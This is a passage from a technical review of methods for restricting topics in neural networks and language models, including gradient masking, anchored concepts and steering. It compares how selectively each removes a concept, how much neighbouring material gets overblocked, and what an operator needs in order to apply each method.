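where v is the direction chosen for red. The penalty is zero when z points exactly along v. Another penalty keeps different colours from bunching together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried a red label, and some of the labels were deliberately unreliable.

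After training, the researchers could suppress red by subtracting its direction from z, or remove it permanently by deleting the weights that used that dimension. The table shows the error in the reconstructed colour, which was zero before either change.

| Colour | Suppressing red | Deleting the weights | Deleting the weights of a reserved dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
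| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second column of results, deleting red also destroyed cyan because the network had used the same dimension for both. For the last column, Fraser and Wielopolski added a penalty that pushed all colours away from that dimension early in training, before the labelled examples drew red back to it. To delete a concept cleanly, the developer therefore has to attract it to a known place and also keep other concepts out of that place.

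Even successful suppression leaves a gradual boundary. The error grows with the square of a colour's cosine similarity to red, so a colour with a similarity of 0.7 has about half of red's error. Orange is therefore partly damaged too. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the work, treats this as desirable because orange is related to red, but it would be overblocking for an operator who wanted to block red and allow orange. A school that blocked weapons this way might make the assistant somewhat worse at discussing kitchen knives.

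The researchers trained 60 networks for each experiment and show results from one of the most selective, though suppression was consistently selective across runs. They have not yet tested the method on language models, where a concept could reach the output through other layers or tokens. Reserving one direction for a concept might also not be enough. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds that several distinct directions give similar control over safety refusals, so removing one might leave others with the same effect.

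### What the operator has to provide

The four approaches need different information and different access to the model.

| Approach | When it applies | What it needs | Nearby permitted material tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | While training a new model | Topic labels on the training text | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
| Concept concentration | While fine-tuning | Harmful requests with written reasoning, and ordinary requests | Safe prompts with alarming words |
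| Task-aware steering | While the model runs | Examples of tasks the model answers and refuses | Legitimate tasks on alarming text |
| Anchored concepts | While training a new network | A few labelled examples | Similar colours |

An operator who reaches a model only through a programming interface can't use any of these methods without the developer's help. Masking is the least accessible, because the developer has to choose the topics before training. It may suit a few dangerous subjects that many operators want to restrict, but a developer is unlikely to build a weather module for an airline. In the children's stories experiment, increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 hardly affected the topics the model should keep, but made removal slightly less complete.

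Steering by task is more practical for an operator running an open model, since it needs examples from the operator's own application but no new training. Concept concentration is between the two in practicality, because it works on an existing model but might require an operator with its own topic rule to write or generate thousands of examples.

### Beyond the labelled examples

No operator can label every case, so the boundary has to extend correctly to unlabelled ones. Masking did this well when Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

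This seems to happen because the reserved weights learn to handle Spanish from the labelled text. They then already help predict unlabelled Spanish text, so most of the learning from that text happens in those weights too. Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage when they removed half the labels from their data. Their modular model isolated the sensitive subjects much better than filtering did, since a filter can only leave out labelled text.

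In both tests, however, the missing labels were a random sample, whereas an operator's omissions are more likely to follow a pattern. A school might label plenty of text about guns and bombs but none about crossbows. The reserved weights would then learn about crossbows only if those weights already helped predict text about them, which depends on how similarly the model treats crossbows and guns. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question. Spanish is also an unusually easy case, because almost every word identifies the language.

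Extending a boundary beyond its labels can also cause overblocking. Wybitul and colleagues treated medicine, chemistry and earth science as material to keep, but masking still moved these subjects away from unrelated ones in their models, about a quarter to a third as far as it moved biology. They suspect this happened because articles on these subjects contain unlabelled biology. Whether the effect counts as overblocking depends on whether the operator wants to remove all biology or keep medicine intact.

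Masking gives developers a way to mark exceptions. They can switch off the reserved weights while the model trains on permitted text, which forces the rest of the model to learn that text. Shilov et al. and Wybitul et al. both chose this text at random from all the non-biology articles. A developer could instead choose the permitted material closest to the blocked topic, such as medical articles, or texts on siege warfare in the school's case. Schwarz's probes improved greatly when their training data included these close cases, but neither masking study tested whether such cases would also help when training a model's own weights.
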